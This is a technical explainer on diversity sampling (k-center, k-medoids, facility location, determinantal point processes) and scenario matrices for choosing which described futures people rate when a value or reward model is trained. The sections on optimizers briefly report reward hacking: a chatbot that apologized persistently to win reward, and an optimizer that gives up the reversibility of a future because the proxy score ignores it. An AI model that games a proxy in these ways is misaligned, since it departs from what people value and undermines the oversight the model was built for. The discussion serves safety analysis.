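# Diversity sampling and structured scenario matrices for spanning possible futures

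## Why the choice of questions matters when people judge described futures

Diversity sampling is a family of machine-learning methods for picking a small set of items that differ from one another, so that a few can represent many. A structured scenario matrix is a table used in foresight, the practice of thinking systematically about the future. It lists the ways the future could vary and the forms each could take, and every combination of these forms is a candidate scenario. Separate communities developed the two tools, but both apply when someone wants to find out which futures people would welcome and has to choose a few to ask about.

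*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 people to take an online questionnaire about AI. One part asked which of 12 scenarios for the coming millennia they preferred, some with machines far beyond human intelligence and some without. The results cover only those 12 scenarios, so predicting what the same people would think of a thirteenth, or of one of the 12 with a single feature changed, requires a model.

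### From answers to a value model

A described future is a text, simulation or story that shows how the world might turn out. A query is one question to one person, usually a request to rate a described future or to choose between two. A value model is trained on the answers to predict how good people would judge a future to be, including futures that no query covered. Machine-learning researchers call this a reward model. Most of the evidence comes from their work on chatbots, where people compare pairs of replies and developers train the chatbot to give the kind of reply people prefer.

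With ratings, training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the numbers people gave. With choices, the usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for statisticians. Every future x has a hidden score v(x), and the chance that a person picks A over B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v(A) − v(B)))

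Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a gap of three gives it 95%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. If v is a weighted sum of features of the future, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. Predictions depend only on differences, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. If a feature is the same in both options of every query, its weight drops out of the formula, and the answers carry no information about that weight.

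In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built something close to a value model from human answers. Paid workers wrote pairs of short situations and ranked each pair by how pleasant the situations would be for the person in them. Other workers re-ranked the pairs, and the team discarded those with substantial disagreement, which left about 23,000. The team then trained language models to output one number per situation and tested whether the order of the numbers matched the human ranking. The situations were small, such as biting into a sour apple. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used material nearer to whole futures, with 500 short texts about the state of the world, such as AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked language models, rather than people, which of two implied states of the world they preferred.

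### Why most futures go unjudged

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that human preference labels are expensive and slow to collect, and that is for judgements of chatbot replies. Judging a described future takes more effort, because the reader has to take in a page or so and imagine living there. Few people would do that carefully a hundred times in an afternoon. Yet if futures can differ along ten dimensions, each with three possible levels, there are 59,049 of them. The number of pairs grows even faster. The 500 outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues make 124,750 pairs, and the team asked about only a selection of them, even though its respondents were language models, which don't get tired.

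Nobody has judged nearly any of the futures a value model scores, so its predictions for them depend on which futures people did judge. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem. Suppose a person only labels cases where one of the two tracks is empty, or where staying on course hits fewer people than diverting would. A consequentialist, who minimizes harm, and a deontologist, who will not divert a train onto anybody, would label all of these cases identically. Even ten thousand more such labels would not distinguish the two, but a single case with five people ahead and one on the side track would.

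*Preferences for the long-term future [an abandoned research idea]*, a forum post that proposes surveys on long-term futures, raises the more basic concern that the long-term future may be so unfamiliar that people's present preferences have no bearing on the plausible scenarios. No method of choosing questions can resolve this. If anything, it is a reason for fuller and more concrete descriptions, which take longer to read and so further reduce the number of questions people can answer.

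### What an optimizer does to the errors

Imperfect extrapolation would be tolerable in a value model used only for a rough picture of opinion, but people usually build these models to find good options. An optimizer is any process that searches for the option the value model scores highest, such as a person sorting a list or a training run that pushes an AI system's behaviour towards higher scores. The value model is then a proxy, meaning the objective that the search maximizes in place of what people value.

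Searching for the highest-scoring future also favors futures that the model has scored too high. Suppose 1,000 futures are all equally good, and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of one point. The average score will be about right, but the highest score will be, on average, more than three points too high. Liu and colleagues conclude that, for chatbots, accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough, because the scoring model needs to be accurate on the responses that optimization will reach.

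Optimization can produce material unlike the data people labelled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a model predicts preferences on the kind of material people labelled and how well it predicts them on the material that optimization produces. The harder the search, the further the optimized material can drift from the labelled material. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an example in which a reward model came to give high scores to replies containing apologies, the chatbot in training began to apologize persistently, and the training run collapsed.

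*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example small enough to calculate exactly, with five possible outputs, two of which are rare and bad but get high proxy scores. The optimizer draws n outputs at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As n grows, the average true reward rises from 0.31 with no selection to about 0.68. It then falls towards 0.10, the true reward of the output with the highest proxy score, because a large enough draw almost always includes that output. True performance can also rise and then fall in real training runs. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model was trained on medical questions against a checklist of grading criteria. Its results on a separate, more trusted score improved until about step 240, peaking at 31.2%, then declined while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

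In both cases some optimization helped, so a flawed value model is still somewhat useful. Developers can also restrain the search. Liu and colleagues list penalties for straying far from a reference model, averages over several reward models, and deductions where the score is uncertain. These methods limit the damage from bad extrapolation, but finding out what people think of the futures in question still requires asking them.

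### Random, informative or spread-out questions

The designer draws the queries from a candidate pool, a large set of described futures. There are broadly three ways to do this.

One way to choose the questions is to pick them at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on AI regulation, asks people to choose between two described proposals, with the level of each attribute (national or international rules, for instance) randomized independently, subject to one constraint. Random selection doesn't require a theory of which options are similar. It also varies any feature that varies in the pool, including those the designer never thought about. The drawback is that small random samples tend to clump, with several similar options and gaps elsewhere.

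Another is to pick by expected information: ask the question whose answer should narrow down the value model most. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, gives the standard formula:

information = H(answer, given the data so far) − average of H(answer, given one particular value model)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the average is over all the value models that still fit the data. Suppose two equally likely models remain, and one predicts with certainty that the person will pick A while the other predicts B. The first term is one bit and the second is zero, so the question provides one bit of information. If both models assign equal probability to A and B because the person is indifferent, the terms cancel and the question provides no information. According to the slides, well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of annotation cost.

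Studies disagree on whether savings of that order appear in practice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one uncertainty-based method with random choice while training language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The method had no consistent advantage and took about 20 times as long to run per round. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat non-adaptive baselines with as little as one-sixth of the annotations. Its own selection rules favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, whereas *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* favours near-ties, so researchers also disagree about which questions are informative. The first two papers used AI judges in place of people.

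Expected information is less reliable when there are very few answers, because it depends on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, and a model trained on a handful of answers estimates that badly. *Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) reports that methods designed for many labelled examples can do dramatically worse than random selection when there are few. Choosing several questions at once adds another problem, because two questions can each be very informative and still be nearly the same. Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* describes this problem for robots. In its simulations, taking the top-scoring questions did worst of four methods. The best method repeatedly found the two most similar questions and deleted the less informative one.

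The remaining way is to choose queries that are spread out, so that they differ from one another and every future in the pool is close to at least one of them. This needs a measure of similarity but no answers, so the designer can do it before the first respondent arrives, which suits a questionnaire. *Fermat ProbCover* (2026) distinguishes choosing the whole set at once from choosing in batches that adapt to earlier answers. The questions in a printed survey are chosen all at once.

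There is decent evidence that spread helps at small budgets, though it comes from image classification. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) grouped a standard set of photographs into clusters and labelled the most typical picture in each. With ten labels in total, a model that also learned from the unlabelled pictures reached 93.2% accuracy, an improvement of 39.4% over random selection. But *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024) found that with fewer than 100 labels on the same photographs, none of the methods it tried, including two diversity methods, reliably beat random choice.

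The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because "spread" covers two aims. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) separates representativeness, where the chosen set mirrors the density of the pool, from geometric coverage, where it reaches across the whole space, including the sparse edges. In the paper's experiments, typical examples worked best early, coverage methods in the middle and uncertainty methods late. The boundaries between these stages lay at thousands of labels, so we can infer little about a nine-question survey except that it falls in the early stage. The experiments also used photographs, which don't require a reader to imagine a society. Still, spread is the natural place to start with a small budget and a questionnaire fixed in advance, and it is the subject from here on.

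### A future with four listed dimensions

A small example will serve throughout. A designer describes futures along four dimensions, with three levels each:

| Dimension | Levels |
|---|---|
| Who takes decisions | elected assemblies / appointed experts / automated systems |
| How wealth is shared | equal shares / a guaranteed minimum / whatever markets yield |
| Pace of change | slow / steady / fast |
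| Amount of human contact | mostly in person / mixed / mostly through machines |

Four dimensions with three levels each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, and the candidate pool contains one written description of each. Only nine queries are available, each asking for a rating of one future, so 72 futures go unrated. There are about 260 billion ways to choose the nine. A random choice leaves out at least one of the twelve levels more than a fifth of the time, whereas a deliberate choice can include every level exactly three times. If each level simply adds or subtracts a fixed amount of value, the value model has nine unknown numbers (a baseline, and two for each dimension). Nine well-chosen ratings are then just enough to determine these numbers, but leave none for checking whether values really add up this way.

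A fifth dimension, which nobody listed, is whether people can later reverse the arrangement. None of the 81 texts mentions it. If readers assume that a bad arrangement can be undone, as people mostly do about political arrangements, their ratings apply only to the reversible version of each future. Counting reversible and irreversible versions separately, there are 162 possible futures, and the ratings cover 81 of them. The value model gives both versions of a future the same score.

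Whether leaving out the fifth dimension, reversibility, does any harm depends on what the optimizer can change. If it can only pick among the 81 descriptions, with reversibility guaranteed from outside, reversibility is safe. If it can change anything about the world, it might give up reversibility to raise the score, because a fast pace of change may be easier to keep up, and a scheme for sharing wealth easier to deliver, when nobody can repeal them. The score would not reflect the loss. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of such failures, argues that optimization pressure systematically pushes towards whatever the proxy does not register.

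Coverage is how completely the chosen queries represent some space, so a claim of coverage is incomplete unless the space is specified. The nine queries may cover the table of 81 very well and still include no questions about half of what can happen. For any method of choosing varied futures, we should therefore ask which space it covers and against what kind of search.

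## Clustering and covering a pool of candidate futures

The candidate pool is the easiest space to cover because the designer already has every future in it. The methods below all need a distance d(x, y) between any two futures. For futures from a table, this can be the number of dimensions on which they differ. For free-form texts, it is usually the distance between their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts it treats as similar lie close together. Whether this is the right distance is a separate problem. The methods differ in their criterion for a good set of queries.

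In a simple example, six futures differ only in the number of hours a day a typical person spends dealing with machines instead of people. The distance between two futures is the difference in hours, and the designer can run only two queries.

| Future | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 16 |

### One query per cluster

k-means splits the pool into k groups. It starts with k arbitrary centres, assigns every future to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to

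minimize the sum, over all futures x, of d(x, centre of x's group)²

The result depends on the starting centres, so people usually run the algorithm several times and keep the best result. The best split into two groups puts A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other, with centres at 1 and 10.3 hours. No future in the pool has a value of 10.3 hours. Similarly, the average of several embeddings is rarely the embedding of any text. The designer therefore asks about B and E, the futures in the pool nearest to the centres.

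k-medoids avoids this detour, because its centres have to be members of the pool. It usually adds up plain distances. Writing S for the set of queries and d(x, S) for the distance from x to the nearest of them, the aim is to

minimize the sum, over all futures x, of d(x, S)

This also selects B and E, with a total of 11 hours. Squaring the distances makes a difference when one future is far from the others. If F moves from 16 to 17 hours, k-means puts it in its own group, while k-medoids still selects B and E.

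Both methods favour typical futures, those near the centre of a dense group. This is sensible if a group's size is informative, for example if the pool contains more versions of the more plausible futures. But if a language model wrote the pool and 400 of its 1,000 texts are variations on one comfortable utopia, the size of that group only reflects what the model tends to write.

Facility location, named after the problem of siting warehouses, uses a similarity s(x, q) instead of a distance:

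maximize the sum, over all futures x, of the largest s(x, q) among the queries q in S

If similarity is a constant minus distance, this is the k-medoids problem again. More often similarity follows a curve such as e^(−γd²), which is 1 for identical futures and close to 0 for distant ones. Leaving a future unrepresented then lowers the total similarity by at most one, however remote the future is, so outliers have even less influence than in k-medoids. The method tends to represent the pool well on average, and γ determines how near a query must be to count as representing a future. The usual algorithm repeatedly adds the query that raises the total most, and is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible total.

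### Covering the outliers

k-center looks only at the worst-represented future:

minimize the largest d(x, S) over all futures x

The goal is to minimize the covering radius, δ. With two queries, the best choice is C and F, which puts every future within 6 hours of a query. The k-medoids choice, B and E, leaves F 8 hours from the nearest query.

k-center is therefore the method that reaches outliers. Boehmer and Wittmann (2025), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, study how to shorten a long list of options for a decision maker. They prove that if one option is farther from all the others than any two of the others are from each other, every optimal k-center set of two or more contains it. This is useful when the outlier is an extreme future about which people feel strongly. It wastes a query when the outlier is a garbled text, so it's worth reading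 the most remote futures before running the algorithm.

On a complete table, such as the earlier one of 81 futures, these differences disappear. No future is an outlier, because each has exactly eight neighbours that differ from it in one dimension. Nine queries can cover the whole table. If the levels are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the first two dimensions take all nine combinations, the third is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the first plus twice the second, with each sum replaced by its remainder after division by three. Each query covers itself and its eight neighbours, and together the nine queries cover each of the 81 futures exactly once. This set minimizes both the largest distance and the sum of distances. The choice between methods matters for uneven pools, which in practice are pools of free-form text.

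### Farthest-first selection

Finding the best k-center set is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. There is a simple approximation, which Wilson (2026), in *Approximating k-Center via Farthest-First on δ-Covers*, credits to Gonzalez (1985):

1. Choose any future as the first query.
2. For every other future, find the distance to its nearest query.
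3. Make the future with the largest such distance the next query.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k queries.

The algorithm chooses three queries from the six futures, starting from A. Each row below shows the distance from every future to the nearest query chosen so far.

| Queries so far | A | B | C | D | E | F | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 16 | F |
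| A, F | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | E |
| A, F, E | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | stop |

The final covering radius is 2, the distance from C to A. The best possible radius with three queries is 1, which comes from choosing B, E and F.

Farthest-first never does worse than this factor of two. Wilson gives the standard proof. Let r be the final covering radius and x a future at distance r from its nearest query. The algorithm always picked the future farthest from its existing queries and never picked x, so each query was at least r from the earlier ones when it was added. The k queries and x are therefore k + 1 futures, all at least r apart. Let R be the covering radius of the best possible set of k queries. Two of the k + 1 futures must share a nearest query in that set, and since each is within R of it, they are at most 2R apart. Hence r ≤ 2R. Improving on the factor of two in general is NP-hard.

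Farthest-first always hits this worst case on the table of 81. Its second query differs from the first in all four dimensions, whereas any two queries in a perfect cover differ in exactly three. It can never find a perfect cover, so its radius with nine queries is 2 instead of 1. For small, regular tables, it is better to construct the cover directly. Farthest-first is more useful for large, irregular pools, since choosing k queries from N futures takes only about k × N distance calculations. For very large pools, Wilson first thins the data so that every point is within a set distance of one that remains. On datasets of one million and five million points, thinning made the selection about 50 times faster and increased the covering radius by 2.7% to 10.7%.

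### Small gaps or wide separation

People often confuse k-center with max-min dispersion, which pushes the queries apart:

maximize the smallest d(p, q) between any two queries p and q in S

With two queries, dispersion selects A and F, the two ends of the scale. They are 16 hours apart, but E is 8 hours from each.

| Two queries | Chosen to minimize or maximize | Sum of distances | Covering radius | Separation |
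|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, E | sum of distances (k-medoids) | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| C, F | covering radius (k-center) | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| A, F | separation (dispersion) | 18 | 8 | 16 |

The confusion arises because farthest-first is the standard algorithm for both problems and is guaranteed to come within a factor of 2 of the optimum for each. The distance from each new query to the nearest earlier one equals the covering radius just before the query was added. *Hierarchical universal open structure dataset for atomistic modeling* (2026) notes that the separation of the chosen set therefore never falls below its covering radius. Boehmer and Wittmann prove that the best separation for k + 1 points is between one and two times the best covering radius for k points. In the example, the best covering radius with two queries is 6 and the best separation with three is 8.

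The optimal sets can still be quite different. In the three-query run above, A, E and F have the widest possible separation, 8 hours, but twice the best covering radius. The gap can be larger when the designer adds quotas, such as one future from each of two groups. Moumoulidou, McGregor and Meliou (2020) show in *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* that an optimal k-center set can then contain two nearly identical items, because the k-center objective doesn't include separation. They also warn against maximizing the sum of all pairwise distances. When they used that rule to choose 14 bike-sharing stations from 30 candidate sites in Boston, it selected sites on the outskirts.

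For training a value model, the covering radius is the more relevant of the two, because it limits how wrong the model can be.

### What a cover guarantees

Let v(x) be the true value of a future and m(x) the value model's prediction. Suppose that both change by at most L for each unit of distance, and that they agree at every query. For any future x, let q be its nearest query, at most δ away. Then

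|v(x) − m(x)| ≤ |v(x) − v(q)| + |v(q) − m(q)| + |m(q) − m(x)| ≤ Lδ + 0 + Lδ = 2Lδ

So the model's error is at most 2Lδ anywhere in the pool. Now let an optimizer pick the future y with the highest predicted value, and let z be the future that is truly best. Since m(z) ≤ m(y),

v(z) ≤ m(z) + 2Lδ ≤ m(y) + 2Lδ ≤ v(y) + 4Lδ

The optimizer therefore loses at most 4Lδ compared with the best future in the pool.

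These bounds are weak. Suppose people rate the table of 81 on a ten-point scale and changing one dimension moves a rating by at most two points, so L = 2. The perfect cover has δ = 1, which allows errors of up to four points and a loss of up to eight. With the farthest-first radius of 2, the loss bound is 16 points, which is larger than the whole scale and so guarantees nothing.

Ignoring the value model and picking the query people rated highest is simpler and has a better guarantee. The best future has a query within δ of it, that query is at most Lδ worse, and the highest-rated query is at least as good as that one. The loss is therefore at most Lδ, or two points in the example. If smoothness is all we know about people's values, the worst-case argument gives no reason to optimize a value model. The model becomes useful when values have more structure, for instance if the effects of the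 dimensions roughly add up.

A more careful choice of model would halve the error bound, but no model could reduce it further. Krieg and Ullrich (2026) work this out for functions on a circle in *Approximation of Functions*, and the argument for the largest error applies to any measure of distance. The answers put an upper and a lower limit on the value of each future, and a model that predicts the midpoint is never wrong by more than Lδ. To see why no model can do better, suppose that every query gets a rating of zero. The true value might rise by L per unit of distance from the nearest query, or fall at the same rate. Both fit the answers, so any model must be wrong by at least Lδ about one of them. Krieg and Ullrich call these "fooling functions". In this setting, choosing later questions based on earlier answers does not help either, so a questionnaire can be printed in advance.

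All of this depends on four assumptions:

- The distance is the right one. Futures that count as close have to be close in the respects people care about.
- Values are smooth. If adding the word "permanently" to a description turns a good future into a terrible one, L is enormous. The answers give only a lower limit on L: two queries three units apart with ratings six points apart show that L is at least 2, but it could be far higher between them. The model has to be smooth as well, which a neural network may not be.
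- The answers are accurate, and the model fits them. Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, prove a version of the 2Lδ bound that adds one term for noise in the answers and another for the model's error on its own training data. A smaller radius reduces neither.
- The optimizer stays inside the covered space. If it can make a future irreversible and the distance ignores reversibility, the irreversible version appears to be at distance zero from the one people judged, and the calculated δ is meaningless.

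A small δ also requires many points when futures vary in many ways, because the size of a cover grows exponentially with the dimension.

### From core-sets to language models

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, brought k-center into the mainstream of deep learning. They wanted to know which images people should label for an image classifier. They treated this as a search for a core-set, a small subset on which a model learns nearly as much as it would from the whole. Their theorem assumes that the classifier makes no errors on the labelled images. With probability 1 − γ, the average error over all n images is then at most

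δ(a + bMC) + √(M² log(1/γ) / 2n)

where a and b measure how quickly the error and the class probabilities change with distance, M is the largest possible error, and C is the number of classes. The number of labels does not appear, so within this bound an extra label helps only if it reduces δ.

In their experiments on three image-recognition tasks, k-center selection beat random choice, several uncertainty-based methods and a clustering method. They suggest that clustering did badly because cluster centres lie in regions the initial random sample had already covered, so it missed the tails of the data. Their full method could leave up to one image in 10,000 uncovered, to avoid using too many labels on a few outliers. It improved accuracy slightly over farthest-first selection, but took about six minutes to choose 5,000 images, compared with two seconds for farthest-first once the distances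 were available.

The result is different for a model that predicts a number instead of a class, such as a value model trained on ratings. Climaco and Garcke used two kinds of model to predict molecular properties on three datasets of roughly 7,000 to 130,000 molecules. Farthest-first selection gave a lower maximum error than random choice, facility location or a k-medoids variant. It gave no significant advantage in average error, and with neural networks trained on 5% of the data it did worse than one of the alternatives.

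Krieg and Ullrich's analysis helps explain the difference. The largest error depends on the biggest hole between the sample points, but a few big holes have little effect on the average error. Random samples usually have only a few, so they are close to optimal for average error. A value model meant to describe average opinion may therefore do fine with random queries. An optimizer searches for the places where the model most overestimates value, so the maximum error matters more, which is a better argument for k-center.

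Recent comparisons on language models mostly measure average performance, and the selectors' advantage over random choice is small. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for choosing prompts from a pool of 90,000, which covered 1,691 tasks such as translation and summarization. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the prompts each method chose and their answers. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, averaged over three runs. The model trained on the whole pool scored 48.94.

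| Selection method | 20,000 prompts | 30,000 prompts | 45,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.67 | 46.28 | 47.85 |
| k-center | 45.83 | 46.47 | 47.74 |
| Facility location (γ = 0.1) | 44.01 | 45.31 | 46.47 |
| Facility location (γ = 0.002) | 44.73 | 46.92 | 47.71 |
| Equal numbers per task | 45.83 | 46.25 | 48.63 |
| More for low-confidence tasks | 47.88 | 48.34 | 48.46 |

k-center never differs from random choice by more than 0.2 points, and facility location depends heavily on γ. (The team also tested determinant-based selection, which rewards variety in a different way.) The clear winner gives every task a minimum number of prompts, where enough exist, and extra ones to tasks on which the untrained model is least confident. On a second pool of 13,500 prompts, it scored 39.74 with 3,000 prompts, against 33.61 for k-center and 33.33 for random choice.

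Arabelly and colleagues present this as evidence for diversity of tasks over diversity of embeddings, but the winning method also uses the model's confidence, which k-center does not. Choosing an equal number of prompts from each task is the fairer comparison. It ties with k-center at 20,000 prompts, is slightly behind at 30,000 and is 0.9 points ahead at 45,000. On a second benchmark, of reasoning tasks, no method won consistently. So I think most of the gain comes from confidence, and the evidence that human-made categories are a better guide than embeddings is weaker. That evidence would still be mildly encouraging for scenario tables, whose dimensions are also human-made categories.

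Clustering did slightly worse than random choice when Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRec*, trained a language model on 1,024 examples to recommend music. On one measure of ranking quality, random examples scored 0.0297 and k-means examples 0.0269. On another measure, random examples scored 0.0657 and k-means examples 0.0654. The team says this is because covering the inputs and outputs does not capture which examples teach the model to reason from one to the other.

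Newer methods tend to combine coverage with other criteria. *Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) clusters the pool and runs farthest-first selection within each cluster, which avoids taking everything from the crowded middle. It uses this small sample to learn which examples most help the model being trained, then chooses the final set by adding that predicted benefit, a quality score and a measure of novelty. With 5% of one image-and-text dataset, the trained model slightly outperformed one trained on all of it. It also beat one trained on a random selection by 7.8 percentage points, with scores expressed as a percentage of the full-data score. The combination did better than its parts, so coverage alone doesn't explain the result.

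These studies used hundreds or thousands of examples, and none tested an optimizer searching for a value model's mistakes. They give little reason to expect k-center to make predictions from nine ratings more accurate on average. The argument for using k-center is its worst-case bound, which helps only if the distance measure reflects what people value.

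## Determinantal point processes for choosing varied sets of questions

The covering radius depends only on the distance from the worst-represented future to its nearest query, whereas a determinantal point process (DPP) scores the chosen set as a whole. A DPP is a rule for drawing a random subset of a pool that makes varied subsets more likely than repetitive ones. Physicists introduced these processes to describe fermions, particles such as electrons that tend to keep apart. Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Determinantal point processes for machine learning*, presented the method to computer scientists, with uses such as varied search results and summaries built from sentences that don't repeat one another.

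### The determinant as a squared volume

The designer starts with a kernel matrix L, a table with one row and one column for each future in the pool. The entry L_ij measures how similar futures i and j are. For a set of futures S, let L_S be the smaller table that keeps only the rows and columns of the futures in S. The process draws S with probability

P(S) = det(L_S) / det(L + I)

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The denominator equals the sum of det(L_S) over every possible S, so the probabilities add up to one.

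Suppose each future has similarity 1 to itself, and two futures have similarity s to each other. The determinant for the pair is 1 − s². A similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19 and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99, so the dissimilar pair is about five times as likely to be chosen.

L has to be a matrix for which each future can stand for an arrow, with the similarity of two futures equal to the dot product of their arrows. If all the arrows have length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them. The determinant for two futures is then the squared area of the parallelogram that their arrows span. At a similarity of 0.9 the arrows are 26 degrees apart and the parallelogram is thin, while at 0.1 they are 84 degrees apart and it is nearly a square. For three futures, the determinant is the squared volume of a slanted box:

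det = 1 + 2·s₁₂·s₁₃·s₂₃ − s₁₂² − s₁₃² − s₂₃²

If all three similarities are 0.5, the determinant is 0.5. If s₁₃ is −0.5 instead, futures 1 and 3 are further apart, but the determinant is zero because the three arrows now lie in one plane. The determinant therefore reflects how much of the space a set spans, which pairwise distances don't measure. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, give this as a reason to prefer determinants to the average distance between items. A few tight clusters far apart can have a high average distance, but their determinant is close to zero because the arrows within a cluster nearly coincide.

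A DPP can only make similar futures less likely to appear together. This is a drawback for a designer who wants matched pairs, such as two futures that are identical except for the pace of change. Comparing people's ratings of such a pair is the most direct way to find out how much the pace of change matters to them, but a DPP tends not to select both futures.

### Weighting futures by quality

Some futures are better material for a questionnaire than others. Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, handle this by splitting each entry of the kernel into two qualities and a similarity:

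L_ij = q_i · s_ij · q_j

The determinant then splits as well:

det(L_S) = (product of q_i² over the futures in S) × det(similarities within S)

Doubling the quality of one future multiplies the determinant of every set that contains it by four. In the two-pair example, the near-duplicate pair has a larger determinant than the dissimilar pair once one of the near-duplicates has more than about 2.3 times the quality of each of the other three futures.

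Quality could be a score for how clear and coherent a text is. This would help with k-center's problem with garbled outliers, because a low score offsets the advantage of being unlike everything else. Using a future's expected appeal as its quality would be riskier, because the queries would concentrate on futures the designer already expects people to like, and the value model would get little data on what people reject.

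### Fixing the number of queries

The standard process also picks the size of the set at random. The table covers an example with three futures, A, B and C, in which A and B have similarity 0.9 and each has similarity 0.1 to C. It gives the probability of every possible draw, first for the standard process and then for a version restricted to sets of two.

| Set | Determinant | Standard process | Two queries only |
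|---|---|---|---|
| No futures | 1 | 15.7% | – |
| A alone | 1 | 15.7% | – |
| B alone | 1 | 15.7% | – |
| C alone | 1 | 15.7% | – |
| A and B | 0.19 | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| A and C | 0.99 | 15.6% | 45.6% |
| B and C | 0.99 | 15.6% | 45.6% |
| A, B and C | 0.188 | 3.0% | – |

The standard process draws sets of varying size, so a designer who can make two queries would get exactly two only about a third of the time. Kulesza and Taskar (2011), in *k-DPPs*, therefore condition on the size. A k-DPP draws only sets of k items, and the probability of each set is its determinant divided by the sum of the determinants over all sets of that size.

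Kulesza and Taskar tested the k-DPP on image search, using it to predict which of two images people would find less similar to five already on display. It did significantly better than maximal marginal relevance, an older rule that adds results one at a time. The human judgements were noisy, though. Even when one of the two candidates was an exact copy of an image on display, only 80.8% of answers picked the other one. In the remaining cases, four out of five judges agreed only about half the time, and Kulesza and Taskar dropped the cases without that agreement. People might well disagree at least as much about which of two described futures is more of a repeat.

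### Drawing a set, or searching for the best one

Adding up determinants over every set of k futures would take far too long, but there is an exact shortcut. It begins with an eigendecomposition, which rewrites L in terms of perpendicular directions. Each direction has one entry per future and a number λ, its eigenvalue, which measures how much of the pool's variation lies along it. To draw k futures:

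1. Choose k of the directions at random, where the chance of each group of k is proportional to the product of its eigenvalues.
2. Choose a future, with probability equal to the average of its squared entries across the remaining directions.
3. Replace the remaining directions with a set that has one fewer, spans part of the same space, and has an entry of zero for the chosen future.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no directions remain.

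For the three futures above, the eigenvalues are 1.92, 0.98 and 0.10. With k = 2, step 1 chooses the directions with the two largest eigenvalues 87% of the time. In both of those directions, A and B have equal entries. Step 2 then picks C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each. If it picks A, step 3 also reduces B's entry to zero, so C must come next. A and B can appear together only if step 1 chose the direction with eigenvalue 0.10, where their entries differ.

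Instead of drawing a set at random, one can look for the most probable set, called the mode. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so people use a greedy search that repeatedly adds the future that raises the determinant most. If all qualities are equal, each step adds the future whose arrow tip is farthest from the flat space spanned by the arrows already chosen. Farthest-first selection is similar, but it considers only the distance to the nearest future already chosen.

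| Task | Steps, roughly | With 10,000 futures and nine queries |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose L (once per pool) | N³ | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Draw one set at random | N × k² | 810,000 |
| Greedy search for the mode | N × k² | 810,000 |
| Compare every set of k | number of sets | about 3 × 10³⁰ |

The greedy search has a weak guarantee. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports that its determinant can be smaller than the best one by a factor that grows roughly like kᵏ, where k is the number of queries. The paper also describes a slower method with a factor of eᵏ, which is still about 8,000 for nine queries. In practice, greedy search tends to do much better than its guarantee. When Kulesza and Taskar used DPPs to summarize news articles, searching for the mode gave better summaries than drawing at random.

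For a questionnaire, the choice between searching for the best set and sampling sets at random depends partly on the number of respondents. If everyone answers the same nine questions, it makes sense to search for the best nine. With hundreds of respondents, the designer can use a single decomposition of the kernel to draw a different varied set for each person, and together the respondents will rate much of the pool. Random draws also vary features that the kernel doesn't measure, which would vary only by chance in a single fixed set.

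### How many queries a kernel allows

The rank of L is the number of independent directions among its arrows. A DPP cannot draw a set larger than this, because any set with more arrows than independent directions has a determinant of zero. For example, three arrows in a plane enclose no volume. To draw a larger set, step 1 of the sampling procedure would need more directions with a positive eigenvalue than exist.

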